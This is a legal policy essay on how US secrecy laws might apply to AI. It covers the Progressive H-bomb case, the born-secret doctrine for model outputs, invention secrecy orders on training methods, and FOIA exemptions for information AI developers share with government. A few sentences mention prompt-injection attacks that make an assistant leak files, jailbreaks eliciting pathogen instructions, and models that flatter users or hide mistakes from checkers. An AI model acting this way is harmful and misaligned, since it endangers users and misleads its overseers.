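In *Near v. Minnesota* (1931), the Supreme Court held that state courts had imposed an unconstitutional prior restraint when they shut down a newspaper under a law against "malicious, scandalous and defamatory" publications. Chief Justice Charles Evans Hughes added that the rule against prior restraints had exceptions. In wartime, for example, the government could stop someone from publishing the sailing dates of troopships or the location of troops. This was a side remark, since the case did not involve war, but later judges have used it as the model for a national security exception.

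The Pentagon Papers case, *New York Times Co. v. United States* (1971), tested that exception during an undeclared war. The papers were a classified Defense Department history of American involvement in Vietnam. The Nixon administration asked the courts to stop the *New York Times* and the *Washington Post* from publishing them, and the Supreme Court refused, 6–3.

The six justices in the majority did not agree on one test. Lawyers most often quote Justice Potter Stewart, who would have allowed an injunction only if publication would "surely result in direct, immediate, and irreparable damage" to the country or its people. Justice William Brennan wanted proof that publication would "inevitably, directly, and immediately" cause a disaster, and gave the example of information that would set off a nuclear holocaust. He found that the government had not offered such proof, even assuming the situation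 amounted to wartime.

Justice Byron White voted against the injunction, at least without "express and appropriately limited" authorization from Congress, although he was sure that publication would do substantial damage. Justice Thurgood Marshall also relied on the lack of a statute authorizing an injunction, noting that Congress had twice refused to pass one. Their opinions left open the possibility of an injunction under the Atomic Energy Act, since section 2280 authorizes injunctions.

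The dissenters would have deferred much more to the President. Justice John Harlan thought judges should check only that the subject fell within the President's foreign relations power and that the relevant department head had personally decided that disclosure would do irreparable harm. His approach lost in 1971, but government lawyers would probably argue for a similar one in wartime.

### United States v. The Progressive

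*The Progressive* was a left-leaning monthly from Madison, Wisconsin, with a circulation of about 40,000. In 1978 its editors asked Howard Morland, a freelance writer who had taken only a few undergraduate science courses, to write about nuclear secrecy. He spent six months reading, visiting weapons plants and museums, and interviewing people, including Energy Department officials. He then wrote an article explaining how he thought a hydrogen bomb worked. The magazine's managing editor believed that secrecy did little to stop other countries from building the bomb and mainly kept Americans from debating it.

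*Born Secret* (DeVolpi, Marsh and colleagues, 1981) describes what happened next. Its four authors were physicists who had reviewed the draft for the magazine in February 1979. Another reviewer, a graduate student, gave his copy to George Rathjens, a political scientist at MIT. Rathjens urged the editors not to print the article, and when they refused, he sent it to the Energy Department. The editors then submitted the final version and asked the department to check it for accuracy. The department replied that the article contained Restricted Data. On March 8 the government asked a federal court in Wisconsin to stop publication, and the next day the court temporarily blocked it.

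The magazine argued that Morland had used public sources, and that other countries already had the information or could get it. It also argued that Congress had made it a crime to "communicate" Restricted Data but had not mentioned publication. The government answered that some of the article's core ideas had never been published, and that even public facts could become dangerous when someone combined them in a new way. It also distinguished Morland's technical information from the history in the Pentagon Papers.

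Judge Robert Warren granted the government a preliminary injunction. He conceded that the article was probably not a do-it-yourself guide, writing that "One does not build a hydrogen bomb in the basement." But he thought the article might help a medium-sized country build one sooner by saving it from dead ends. He held that "communicates" included publishing in a magazine, and he saw no reason the public needed the technical details for an informed debate. He compared publishing the article to publishing the troop movements discussed in *Near*.

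The physicists had disagreed, finding some plausible ideas in the article that were new to them, but also serious errors and none of the measurements a bomb designer would need. They thought a country starting from the article would still need a program costing billions of dollars.

Warren said the harm met the Pentagon Papers standard, but a country that might, after years of work, get a hydrogen bomb somewhat earlier does not pose an "immediate" danger in the ordinary sense. He seems to have accepted a lower probability and a longer delay because the possible harm was so large. He wrote that the case was difficult because a mistake could kill people on an "awesome" scale. A judge hearing an AI case during a war might reason the same way.

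The magazine appealed, but no appeals court decided the case. In September 1979 the *Press Connection*, a Madison newspaper, published a letter containing essentially the same information. The government dropped its lawsuit, the injunction ended, and *The Progressive* printed the article that autumn. The physicists describe the delay of about six months as the longest prior restraint in American history.

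### What a moot case can prove

A case becomes moot when events leave the court with nothing useful to decide. The government's lawyers can still cite Warren's opinion, and another judge may find it persuasive. In it, Warren, a federal judge, read section 2274 to cover a magazine, accepted that a new combination of public facts could be Restricted Data, and used section 2280 to stop publication.

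Warren's ruling does not bind any other judge. He was a trial judge ruling at an early stage, when the government had to show only that it would probably win. The House Committee on Government Operations noted that he did not specifically address the born-secret doctrine, because he based his decision on the harm he expected from this particular article. A government lawyer who cites the case to argue that a subject is secret by law, with no need to prove harm, is claiming more than Warren decided. Floyd Abrams, a leading press lawyer, told the committee that such an argument would be unconstitutional.

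The case also offers little guidance on criminal punishment after publication, which is not a prior restraint and faces different constitutional tests. Cheh thought section 2274 would fail those too. The "reason to believe" standard is easy to meet and "all data" is very broad, so she thought the section threatened ordinary public debate about nuclear energy. She also doubted that courts could treat technical instructions as equivalent to the harm they make easier, since the same reasoning would apply to chemical formulas and much else.

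For officials, the practical lesson of the *Progressive* case may matter more than the legal one. The injunction bound the magazine but not others who could work out the same information. If several AI labs are likely to find a training method within months of each other, an order against one may not keep the method secret for long.

### When an AI model produces nuclear secrets

In *AI “Born Secret”?*, Kylie Zhang and Peter Henderson, who work on AI and law at Princeton University, argue that the Act may already apply to AI models. They think a model that tells a user how to build a nuclear weapon could be communicating Restricted Data, even if it pieced the answer together from public sources, as Morland did. They add that the Energy Secretary or the NRC could subpoena a developer to examine a suspect model's outputs.

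They distinguish between open and closed models. If a developer publishes weights from which people can extract nuclear weapons information, the weights, or the relevant part of them, might be born secret. If the developer keeps the weights private and filters the model's answers, perhaps only an answer that gets past the filter would be born secret. Their practical concern is that a developer can repair a filter but cannot recall weights people have already downloaded.

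This distinction is sensible policy, but the statute does not clearly support it. Restricted Data is a category of information, and a filter does not change what a model's weights contain. If weights that can produce a bomb design "incorporate" Restricted Data, then private weights do so as much as published ones. The two cases differ because a developer that publishes weights transmits them to everyone, while one that keeps them on a company server may not transmit them to anyone. On this reading, a developer that sent its private weights to a cloud provider might also be transmitting Restricted Data, though a prosecutor would still have to prove the required state of mind.

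The argument is weaker on intent. Zhang and Henderson suggest that developers' own warnings could show that they had "reason to believe" their models would cause harm. They quote Anthropic's 2024 statement that it was "substantially closer" to the point where models might pose real nuclear and other risks. They also note that Warren seemed to infer the magazine's state of mind from the danger of the article. But section 2274(b) requires reason to believe that the data *will* be used to cause injury or give a foreign nation an advantage. A general warning about future models is weak evidence that a developer knew a particular answer contained Restricted Data and that someone would use it that way.

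The case would be stronger if a developer released a model's weights after its own tests had shown that the model could produce a workable weapon design. This gives developers an unfortunate incentive not to test, because a prosecutor would then have less evidence of what they knew. Even a careful company may not be able to interpret its results, because judging whether an answer is accurate can require someone with a security clearance. An inaccurate answer is not necessarily safe either, since the definition covers "all data" and Morland's draft also contained errors.

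It is also unclear who "communicates" when a chatbot answers a question. The model has no legal duties. The company's servers send the answer, but its employees may never read it. The user receives the information, but section 2275 punishes acquiring it only if the user intends to injure the United States or help a foreign nation. A student who asks out of curiosity has probably committed no crime by reading the answer. If the student then posts it online, section 2274 could apply to the student more easily than to the company. Courts have not settled any of this. Publishing weights is a simpler case because the company chooses to do it.

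Prosecutors might avoid such a case even if they thought they could win, because proving that an answer contained Restricted Data might require them to confirm in court which parts were right. Mark and Scher (2025) point out in *Governing AI R&D* that the risk of revealing more secrets at trial often leads the government to handle leaks quietly. Prosecutions for leaking Restricted Data are rare, and the government has often charged people under the Espionage Act instead.

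In practice the government has relied on cooperation. The National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the part of the Energy Department responsible for nuclear weapons, began testing Anthropic's Claude models for nuclear risks in 2024. Its experts can judge in a secure setting whether an answer is dangerous, which uncleared company employees cannot do. Anthropic reported in August 2025 that it and the NNSA had built a classifier, a program that separates harmless conversations about nuclear topics from worrying ones. The NNSA supplied a list of warning signs that it could share with the company, and the classifier was right 96% of the time in early tests.

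This work probably prevents more harm than a prosecution would, but it leaves the public with little evidence. A developer can report that the NNSA tested its model but may be unable to say which answers worried the testers, because confirming an answer could itself disclose Restricted Data. Zhang and Henderson also worry that private conversations with the government suit a few large labs better than smaller developers. They want officials to publish clear thresholds and a process that any developer can use. They suggest that if ordinary people will soon have models that can reconstruct nuclear secrets, governments should perhaps worry less about the information and more about the later steps toward a weapon.

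### What an AI version would cover

The Act does not cover AI methods as such. A technique for training a language model is not data about atomic weapons, special nuclear material or nuclear energy, even if the resulting model is militarily important. AI built for nuclear work is an exception. If a weapons laboratory trained a model to predict how a warhead design would perform, information about that model could easily be data "concerning" the design of atomic weapons.

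To cover AI generally, Congress would have to write a new definition. Following the nuclear one as closely as possible, it might read:

*AI Restricted Data means all data concerning (1) the design, training or use of frontier AI models; (2) the production of model weights; or (3) the use of model weights to perform tasks, except data that the government has released.*

This may be less narrow than it looks beside "all AI research". If "design" kept its meaning from the nuclear law, it would include theories and experiments as well as finished models.

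Suppose a graduate student, using a small model on a university computer, discovers that reordering the training examples reduces the computing power needed for training. The method would probably work on a frontier model too, so her result concerns frontier training. It would be secret as soon as she wrote it down, even if she had never worked with a frontier developer. If the new law copied section 2274(b), she could commit a crime by submitting the paper to a conference, because she would have reason to believe that foreign developers would benefit.

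Almost every page of a system card would qualify as restricted, because the whole document is about a frontier model. The developer would need government permission to tell its customers that the model sometimes invents legal citations. The ban would also conflict with state laws that require developers to publish.

If a shop owner asks a frontier chatbot why it keeps getting invoice totals wrong, and the chatbot suggests a better way to word the request, the answer would be born secret because it is data about using a frontier model. The shop owner probably would not be committing a crime by reading the tip or passing it to a colleague, because neither act would give anyone reason to expect harm. But the government would be creating millions of new secrets a day, most of them worthless, and nobody could review them all for release.

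Nuclear secrecy never faced this problem because few people produced nuclear weapons information by accident. Physical barriers also helped. Mark and Scher point out that a country that knows how to build a bomb still needs plutonium or enriched uranium, which are hard to get. Frontier AI also requires large numbers of advanced chips, but researchers can test many ideas on much less hardware and share them instantly.

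A more carefully drafted law could cover only instructions detailed enough to reproduce a training method, and only after an official had listed that method. All three examples would then usually fall outside it. But the information would no longer be born secret, so the law would be an ordinary classification system extended to private research. It would work only if officials noticed a new method before its inventors published it.

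Mark and Scher consider a law that would let agencies classify kinds of AI research even when private researchers did the work, and they use the Atomic Energy Act as their precedent. They call such a law sound policy but do not specifically recommend giving it priority. They mainly try to work out whether courts would uphold it.

They conclude that the President could not create such a system alone. Since *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022), the Supreme Court has required clear authorization from Congress before an agency decides questions of major economic or political importance, and they think controlling AI research would certainly count. They consider the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that gives the President broad powers over industry for national defense, too risky a basis because Congress wrote it to secure supplies, not to restrict them.

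Ordinary rulemaking would also be too slow. Mark and Scher estimate up to 90 days for White House review of a significant proposed rule, 30 to 60 days for public comment and up to 90 more days for a final review. That is seven or eight months, not counting the time to draft the rule. By then, a method that gave its inventor a three-month lead would no longer need protection. Agencies can skip public comment for military matters and emergencies, and Congress could waive other steps, so a wartime rule could be faster. It would probably also be vaguer, which would make it easier to challenge.

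The First Amendment would be the hardest obstacle. Mark and Scher expect courts to treat an order against publishing AI research as a classic prior restraint, with the strongest protection for academic work and possibly less for commercial research and computer code. The government would then have to meet something like Stewart's standard. In *The Progressive* everyone agreed that hydrogen bombs could destroy cities, but Mark and Scher wrote in 2025 that nobody had demonstrated comparable destruction by AI. A devastating AI cyberattack during a war might change how judges see the danger, but the government would still have to show that the paper it wanted to stop would cause direct and immediate harm. That would be very hard for a paper about making training cheaper and much easier for one containing a working attack on a hospital network.

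Some people who want to copy the Atomic Energy Act are not talking about its secrecy rules. De La Bruyère (2025), a China policy specialist at the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, praises the 1954 law for letting private companies commercialize nuclear technology under central federal oversight. Congress could create a federal AI regulator on that model without adopting the Restricted Data rules, so a bill said to follow the Atomic Energy Act may not include them.

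## Secrecy orders on AI inventions

A patent gives an inventor exclusive rights to an invention for a limited time. In exchange, the inventor must describe it well enough for others in the field to make and use it, and that description could help an enemy. The Invention Secrecy Act of 1951 therefore lets the government withhold a patent and forbid the applicant to disclose the invention. Unlike the law on Restricted Data, the Act isn't limited to one subject, so it could cover an AI training method today. But it applies only to inventions in patent applications, and AI developers can choose not to file applications for their best methods.

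### From application to order

The Patent and Trademark Office (USPTO) screens every patent application against lists of sensitive technologies that the defense agencies supply and keep secret. *Dubiously Constitutional, Partially Obsolete* (Nestor, 2026) compares a 1971 list that the government later released with a 2009 version in which officials blacked out everything but broad headings such as "Vehicles". The 1971 list included inflatable boats and solar generators. Outsiders cannot tell whether the current list mentions machine learning.

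An agency with a property interest in the invention can demand a secrecy order if disclosure "might" harm national security. If the government has no such interest, the Commissioner of Patents shows the application to the Defense Department, the Energy Department or another agency that the President has designated for this purpose. If that agency concludes that disclosure "would be detrimental to the national security", the U.S. Code's *Secrecy of Certain Inventions and Filing Applications in Foreign Country* (35 U.S.C. 181) requires the Commissioner to issue the order.

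In 1979, the USPTO received 107,409 patent applications, referred 4,829 to defense agencies and issued 243 secrecy orders, according to the House Committee on Government Operations. When they arrived, 200 of the applications under secrecy orders already had classification markings, mostly because the government or its contractors had filed them.

USPTO's *Agency Information Collection Activities* (2025) describes three types of secrecy order. The mildest allows wide use of the invention but controls disclosures that would be unlawful exports. Another requires the applicant to handle classified technical data like other classified material. The third, a general order, is for cases that fit neither description.

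Inventors cannot avoid the screening by filing abroad first. Someone who makes an invention in the United States needs a license to file for a foreign patent, unless six months have passed since the American filing without a secrecy order. An inventor who files abroad without a required license can lose the American patent. These licenses are routine, and the USPTO expects about 6,900 requests a year from people who have not yet filed in the United States.

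### What the recipient may and may not do

David Pelton Moore, the inventor of a rubber-based explosive, received a secrecy order in 1956. He told the House committee that it prohibited him from describing the invention to anyone who had not already known of it. The United Mine Workers had been interested in financing production, and the order ended that. Someone who willfully discloses an invention under an order can go to prison for two years and pay a $10,000 fine. The USPTO can also declare the invention abandoned, and the applicant then loses the patent and any claim against the government.

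Withdrawing a patent application does not free a developer to publish an invention that is under a secrecy order. The USPTO told the committee that an order covers the subject matter of the application and stays in force even if the applicant abandons the application.

The recipient of a secrecy order can ask for a permit to tell particular people, or for the order to end, but the agency that requested the order decides both requests. The USPTO expects about 20 petitions a year to disclose an invention or modify an order, and five to rescind an order. An applicant who loses can appeal to the Secretary of Commerce. Only three appeals reached the Secretary between 1958 and 1980, and each order ended before the Secretary ruled.

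The government owes compensation for the damage a secrecy order causes, but the applicant can claim it only after the USPTO has found that the invention would otherwise qualify for a patent. If the two sides cannot agree on a full settlement, the agency that requested the order can pay up to 75% of what it considers fair, and the applicant can sue for more. The committee called the right to compensation "more illusory than real". Between 1945 and 1980, inventors filed only 29 such claims with the Defense Department, about one for every thousand orders its patent board requested, and the department rejected ten of them.

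The right to compensation could be worth even less to an AI developer. Courts often reject patents on abstract mathematical ideas, and a training method can look like one. An agency can silence the developer whether or not the method is patentable, but the developer has to show that the method is patentable before collecting anything. It would also have to prove its losses, which is difficult if it can keep using the method privately.

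### The wartime clause

For a secrecy order to continue in peacetime, the agency must decide each year that the national interest still requires it. War or a declared national emergency suspends this requirement for existing and new orders. The suspension lasts until one year after hostilities end or six months after the emergency ends. During that time, an agency may end an order but does not have to reconsider it.

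President Truman declared an emergency over Korea in December 1950, and Congress did not end its legal effects until September 1978. Secrecy orders therefore stayed in force without any required review until March 1979. In the review that followed, agencies renewed 3,300 of them. Three of the patent applications still secret in 1980 dated from 1933 and 1936.

President Carter declared an emergency over Iran in November 1979, and later presidents kept renewing it. Read literally, the emergency clause would have suspended yearly review of secrecy orders ever since. Yet the House committee wrote in 1980 that no war or emergency was extending the orders any longer, and the USPTO still describes yearly renewals. This is probably because a President who declares an emergency must name the statutes he is using. If so, a President could suspend yearly review by naming section 181 in a new declaration,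 which would avoid any argument about whether an undeclared conflict counts as a war.

### How many orders there are

The Federation of American Scientists' *Invention Secrecy Activity* reports the annual figures, which come from the USPTO. "John Doe" orders are secrecy orders on inventors who are neither government employees nor contractors.

| Fiscal year | In force at year's end | New | Rescinded | New John Doe orders |
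|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 5,915 | 45 | 8 | 21 |
| 2021 | 5,976 | 61 | 0 | 29 |
| 2022 | 6,057 | 87 | 6 | 1 |
| 2023 | 6,155 | 125 | 27 | 25 |
| 2024 | 6,471 | 356 | 40 | 0 |
| 2025 | 6,543 | 102 | 30 | 18 |

The figures in the last row come from less official sources. The patent attorney Steve Hansen gives the total and the John Doe figure in *Your patent sucks* (2026). The numbers of new and rescinded orders come from an unsigned web page, *National Security and the Suppression of Invention*, but they are consistent with the total, since 6,471 plus 102 minus 30 is 6,543.

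The jump in 2024 came mostly from the Navy (168 new orders) and the Air Force (113). Private inventors received none of that year's orders. In 2018 they had received 43 of the 85 new orders, according to the Federation of American Scientists.

Nobody outside the government knows how many secrecy orders concern AI, because the published figures are broken down by sponsoring agency and type of order but not by technology. Some of the recent Navy and Air Force orders could easily cover AI for weapons or sensors. No order on a method for training frontier models seems to be publicly known.

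These numbers are far smaller than those of the Second World War. *The Hidden Costs of Securing Innovation* (Gross 2022) puts the wartime total at about 11,200 secrecy orders, or roughly one for every 25 patent applications. The number in force rose from 727 just after Pearl Harbor to 8,293 at the end of 1944. The USPTO canceled nearly all of the orders on November 30, 1945, and fewer than 800, mostly on nuclear work, remained by the end of that year.

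The USPTO now receives about 600,000 applications a year, so the same rate would mean 24,000 new orders annually. Only a few dozen employees work on invention secrecy, according to a former Commissioner of Patents' court declaration quoted in IPWatchdog's *Patent Examiners’ Union Moves to Enjoin Trump from Barring Membership* (2025). During the war, the Army and Navy used more than 300 technical staff to review applications. A wartime government that wanted to screen AI inventions carefully would need reviewers who understood them, and it would be competing with the labs to hire them.

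### A training method in wartime

Suppose the United States goes to war in January 2028. In March, a developer applies for a patent on a method for training AI models with a third less computing power. The developer paid for the work itself and has no government contract. An examiner finds that the application fits a category on the secret list and refers it to the Defense Department, where reviewers conclude that publication would help the enemy. The developer receives a general secrecy order in June.

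The company can keep training models with the method, and the engineers who already know it can keep discussing it with each other. But the company would need a permit before explaining the method to a new engineer, or to an outside evaluator who wanted to know whether it makes the model harder to monitor. The company could still publish a system card with the model's test results and known faults. It is less clear whether the card could say that the new method had made the model's written reasoning less reliable, since the ban also covers "material information" about the invention. A careful lawyer would ask for written permission, and the sponsoring agency might take months to reply.

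Meanwhile, a rival American lab finds the same method in July. It doesn't know about the order, and the criminal penalty applies only to people who do. If the rival publishes a paper without seeking a patent, it doesn't violate the Act. If rivals typically need about three months to rediscover a method, screening alone could take up most of the time in which secrecy would be useful. In early 1980, the USPTO had a backlog of up to 64 working days before screening began.

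If the fighting stops in September 2029, the first developer's order continues until September 2030 unless the agency ends it early. By then the method would probably be obsolete or common knowledge.

### Inventions that never reach the patent office

The developer in this example could have avoided the order by not filing a patent application. A company that runs its models on its own servers can profit from a training method without showing it to anyone, so it often has little need for a patent. The government has made the same choice. In 1937 an Army board decided that two inventions by the codebreaker William Friedman were too important to describe in even a secret application.

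Inventors can also get around secrecy orders by publishing before they apply for a patent. American law gives them a year after disclosing an invention to apply. Nestor argues that the patent reform that took effect in 2013 widened this loophole, because it protects inventors who disclose abroad and sometimes rewards those who disclose early. An AI researcher can post a paper online and apply for a patent months later, when a secrecy order would have little left to protect.

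Heavy use of secrecy orders could widen the gap. Gross found that firms with many orders in the Second World War moved their patenting into other fields, and some stopped patenting for a time. The shift lasted until at least 1960. Later inventors also built less on patents that had been secret for long periods. But the orders do seem to have kept inventions secret, since new technical terms from the titles of secret patents rarely appeared in print until the war ended.

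That success might not carry over to AI. Wartime firms often needed patents because anyone who bought a product could take it apart, whereas a chatbot's customers can't easily work out how its developer trained it. Gross also found that the orders hurt large firms less, and suggests that some incumbents may even gain when secrecy holds back a competitor. Small companies with a good idea but no large computing cluster are the AI inventors most likely to need a patent, and they would have the most to lose from a secrecy order.

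### The cryptography disputes of 1978 to 1981

The best-known fight over secrecy orders concerned private research on computer security. George Davida, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin–Milwaukee, had invented a device to protect computers from intruders, partly with a grant from the National Science Foundation (NSF). The university's patent foundation applied for a patent in October 1977. On April 21, 1978, the foundation, Davida and a graduate student received a secrecy order that the National Security Agency (NSA) had requested. The order carried a threat of prison but did not explain what the danger was or how to appeal.

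Davida first learned of the secrecy order by telephone, while students waiting to see him listened. He could not see how to obey it. His department had been sending a technical report on the work to anyone who asked, and he now had to name the recipients, which would involve colleagues. Newspapers reported the story, and the order ended in June.

At about the same time, Carl Nicolai and two co-inventors received a secrecy order on a cheap voice scrambler for telephones and radios. Nicolai accused the NSA of trying to limit Americans' privacy. The order ended in October 1978, and the inventors got their patent in early 1980.

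Admiral Bobby Inman, the NSA's director, told Congress that the law was sound but officials had applied it carelessly. In Davida's case, a mid-level employee had tried to protect something that was already widely known. The agency's experts had disagreed about Nicolai's scrambler, and Inman had decided quickly. He said a board of senior employees would now have to approve any new request. He had also said there would have been "no question of a secrecy order" if Davida had published in a journal.

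Inman still wanted some control over what researchers published. In the summer of 1980 he wrote to the NSF about research proposals by Leonard Adleman and Ronald Rivest, two of the inventors of RSA encryption. The NSA thought publishing the likely results would seriously harm national security and suggested that both men discuss funding with it instead, according to the National Academies' *Scientific Communication and National Security* (1982).

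The American Council on Education, a group representing universities, had meanwhile brought researchers and NSA officials together in a Public Cryptography Study Group. *Report of the Public Cryptography Study Group* (Denning, 1981), published in a leading computing journal, contains the group's proposal that authors voluntarily send papers to the NSA before publication. The NSA could ask for changes, which the authors could refuse. Davida belonged to the group and wrote a dissent. Landau, in *Primes, Codes and the National Security Agency*, described the agreement as the end of mathematicians' freedom from such restraint.

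Voluntary review covered papers that patent law could not restrict, but it depended on authors trusting the NSA. The House committee described the agency's usual message as "We'd rather you didn't publish this, but we can't tell you why." Friction continued for years, and the National Academies' *Cryptography's Role in Securing the Information Society* (1996) lists NSA review of material for open meetings as one cause.

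### Are the orders constitutional?

The House committee studied these disputes in 1980 and did not declare the Act unconstitutional. It found that no court had ever reviewed whether a secrecy order was justified or tested the Act against the First Amendment. The government had also never prosecuted anyone for breaking an order. The Justice Department's witness conceded that a flat ban on private speech raises a First Amendment issue, but declined to say how a court should resolve it. The committee used its strongest language about the wider effort to restrict cryptography, which it said posed "enormous questions of constitutional validity".

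The committee asked Congress to justify peacetime secrecy orders explicitly and to replace "detrimental to the national security" with a standard that officials could show had been met. It also wanted Congress to consider letting the Commissioner refuse an agency's request. The current statute still uses the old standard and doesn't let the Commissioner refuse.

Courts have not settled the question since. In *Damnjanovic v. U.S. Department of the Air Force* (2015), inventors of a defense against heat-seeking missiles argued that a secrecy order had violated their freedom of speech. The Air Force had already lifted the order, so the judge held that they could no longer bring that claim. Nestor points out that if inventors sue while an order is in force, the government can invoke the state secrets privilege to keep evidence out or end the case. She thinks the Act as a whole may survive, but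 a private inventor could have a strong case against a particular order.

A wartime AI developer would at least have time to sue, since the secrecy order on its invention would last for years. But judges would probably be more willing to believe that disclosure was dangerous, and the developer might have trouble disproving a danger that officials described only in secret.

### Stretching or amending the Act

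Officials could greatly expand the use of secrecy orders without Congress. They could add AI training to the category list, and the public might never learn of it. In 1943 the military's patent board drafted a request for every application that mentioned radar, including some it had already reviewed. A similar request for language models would be easy to write, though it might bring in more applications than reviewers could easily handle. The President could also designate more agencies to ask for orders.

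Government funding could also make secrecy orders easier to impose, because an agency with a property interest in an invention can use the looser "might" standard. In 1951 an official asked Congress whether a nonexclusive right to use an invention would count as a property interest, and in 1980 the House committee found the question still unanswered. Officials might therefore claim such an interest in inventions that an AI company made with federal research money.

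None of this would give the government power over an invention before someone applies for a patent on it. A secrecy order requires an application, and the Act doesn't let officials order a company to file one. The Justice Department's witness said in 1980 that the government might have no remedy against a stranger who discloses private information, unless a statute applied or the danger was extraordinary.

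Congress could supply that statute, and it has acted quickly before. It revived invention secrecy in July 1940, more than a year before the United States entered the war, and strengthened the penalties in 1941. In 2012, the USPTO asked for comments on extending secrecy orders to protect American companies' economic advantage. Business and patent groups objected that this would deprive inventors of technical information and discourage research. Nestor proposes a narrower change, in which inventors in sensitive fields would lose the right to publish before filing, but the government would have to tell them which fields those are.

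For AI, that change would apply to researchers who publish first and still want a patent, but not to those who never wanted one. A law that covered the second group would be harder to defend because, unlike patent applicants, they aren't asking the government for a monopoly or anything else. To identify new methods before publication, officials would probably have to make developers report their research as they did it, which would give the government access to far more private AI research than it has now.

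## Withholding what AI companies tell the government

AI companies already give federal officials a good deal of private information, including reports of software flaws and early access to new models. Anyone can request an agency's copy under FOIA, so a company that fears publicity may tell the agency nothing. Since 2001, Congress has passed two laws to address that fear, and the Supreme Court has made an older exemption easier to use. All three exemptions apply to the government's copy. In 2026, the Trump administration relied on two of them to withhold records about its reviews of frontier models, and the lawsuit over that refusal is probably the best guide to how much AI information the exemptions cover.

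### Protected Critical Infrastructure Information

After the attacks of September 11, 2001, officials wanted the companies that own power grids, pipelines and phone networks to tell them where those systems were weak. The companies worried that competitors, plaintiffs' lawyers or terrorists would get the reports through FOIA. Congress responded with the Critical Infrastructure Information Act of 2002, part of the law that created the Department of Homeland Security (DHS). The act covers information about the security of critical infrastructure that is "not customarily in the public domain", such as an assessment of a system's weaknesses or an account of a past attack.

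Suppose an AI developer finds that its model can break into the software that runs a regional power grid, and it wants to warn DHS. Under the department's regulations, the report becomes Protected Critical Infrastructure Information (PCII) in four steps:

1. The developer sends DHS the report with a written statement that it is submitting the information voluntarily and expects the Act's protection. It also certifies that the information is not customarily public.
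2. DHS treats the report as protected from the moment it arrives.
3. Staff acknowledge the report within 30 days, check that it meets the definition and ask for anything missing.
4. If the report qualifies, they mark it as PCII. If it does not, the developer can choose whether DHS keeps it without protection.

DHS then has to refuse FOIA requests for the report. If it shares the report with a state energy office, that office cannot release it under the state's public records law. If the developer submitted the report in good faith, nobody may use it directly in a civil lawsuit without the developer's written consent. A federal employee who knowingly leaks it faces a fine, up to a year in prison and loss of their job. Officials may still use it in criminal investigations, give it to Congress and issue public warnings that leave out the source.

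PCII protection does not expire. DHS can remove it only if the developer asks, or if officials find that the information was customarily public when the developer submitted it.

The Act does not restrict anyone who gets the same information independently. If an engineer at the utility tells a journalist about the flaw, the journalist can publish it. A state regulator with the power to demand the developer's own copy can still do so, and so can a plaintiff in a lawsuit. A developer that has a duty to file a report with another federal agency must still file it there after sending it to DHS.

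In *County of Santa Clara v. Superior Court* (2009), the county had submitted its digital map of land parcels to the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) as protected critical infrastructure information (PCII), then refused to release it under California's public records law. A state appeals court held that the Critical Infrastructure Information Act restricts governments that receive PCII from DHS, not those that submit it, so the county had to release the map. By the same reasoning, an AI developer could not avoid a duty to report to California by first sending the same information to DHS.

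When Congress was debating the Act, critics such as Senator Patrick Leahy warned that companies could hide embarrassing facts by giving them to the government. The exception for independently obtained information partly addresses that objection. It helps much less with AI, because often nobody outside the developer can discover the facts independently.

### Are AI developers critical infrastructure?

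Federal law defines critical infrastructure as physical or virtual systems so vital that their incapacity or destruction would have a "debilitating impact" on national security, the economy, or public health or safety. The 2024 presidential memorandum on federal critical infrastructure policy lists 16 sectors, including information technology, but AI has no sector of its own.

An AI developer could therefore count as critical infrastructure for some of its work but not the rest. A data center whose models help run hospitals or emergency call centers might well meet the definition. A cluster that a lab uses only to train experimental models probably would not, since the public could manage without it for a while. Executive Order 14409 refers to "the AI industry and operators of critical infrastructure" as two groups, which suggests its drafters did not assume every AI company belonged to both.

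PCII protection depends more on what a report is about than on who submits it. Any person or company can submit information about critical infrastructure, so the developer in the power grid example qualifies even if it owns none. A finding that the developer's model flatters users, or hides mistakes from the people checking its work, would be much harder to fit under the Act.

That would change if the President made AI a critical infrastructure sector. This would not require a new law, because Congress has told the Secretary of Homeland Security to review the list of sectors regularly and recommend changes to the President. The PCII definition includes past "operational problems" in critical infrastructure if they relate to its security. If frontier models were themselves critical infrastructure, a developer could argue that most of its serious safety failures were such problems. DHS would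 then have to withhold far more of what it learned about AI, although developers' duties to publish would stay the same.

The White House's July 2025 AI Action Plan called for a DHS-led center where companies could share information about threats to AI security. Such a center can operate without a new critical infrastructure sector for AI, but it needs legal protection for what companies share.

### The 2015 Act

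The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 supplies much of that protection. It shields companies from lawsuits and antitrust claims when they share two kinds of information under its rules. One is the "cyber threat indicator", meaning information necessary to describe or identify such things as:

- a security flaw, or a way to exploit one
- a method of getting past a security control, including by tricking a legitimate user
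- suspicious probing of a network
- the harm an attack caused, including what the attacker stole
- "any other attribute of a cybersecurity threat", unless another law forbids disclosing it

The other is the "defensive measure", a technique or tool for detecting, preventing or reducing a threat to an information system. Before sharing either kind, a company must remove personal information it knows is unrelated to the threat.

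When a company gives this information to the federal government under the Act, agencies must withhold it "without discretion", whereas they can often choose to release other exempt records. The Act also overrides state and local records laws. Regulators generally cannot use a shared indicator to regulate the company's lawful activities.

The method thieves use to copy a model's weights is clearly a cyber threat indicator. So is a flaw that a model finds in a hospital's software, or a hidden instruction on a web page that makes an AI assistant leak its user's files. A jailbreak that gets a model to explain how to make a pathogen is harder to classify. The Act covers threats to information systems and the information on them, but here the computer works normally and the danger is to people elsewhere. The developer could argue that the safeguard it bypasses is a security control, but the Act's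 other definitions suggest that Congress meant controls that protect computers and data.

Congress wrote the Act before chatbots were common, and it does not specifically address AI. Protect Democracy's *Memorandum of Points and Authorities* (2026), a brief in the lawsuit over the White House framework, notes that commentators regard the Act's application to AI-assisted sharing as unsettled.

### A law that keeps expiring

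The 2015 Act lapsed on September 30, 2025, at the end of its ten-year term. Congress restored it about six weeks later and then extended it to September 30, 2026. Protect Democracy's brief describes only the 2025 lapse, but Bureaucracy Times' *Congress Has Let the Government's Cyber Info-Sharing Law Lapse Twice* (2026) reports two. The second was probably a gap of a few days around the start of February 2026, after one extension ended and before the next was signed.

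As the September deadline approached, the Senate put another extension into a stopgap spending bill (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Stopgap funding bill temporarily extends key cyber info-sharing law*). The bill became law, and as of November 2 it kept the protections in place until December 11 (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Industry groups urge Congress to renew cyber threat-sharing law through defense authorization*).

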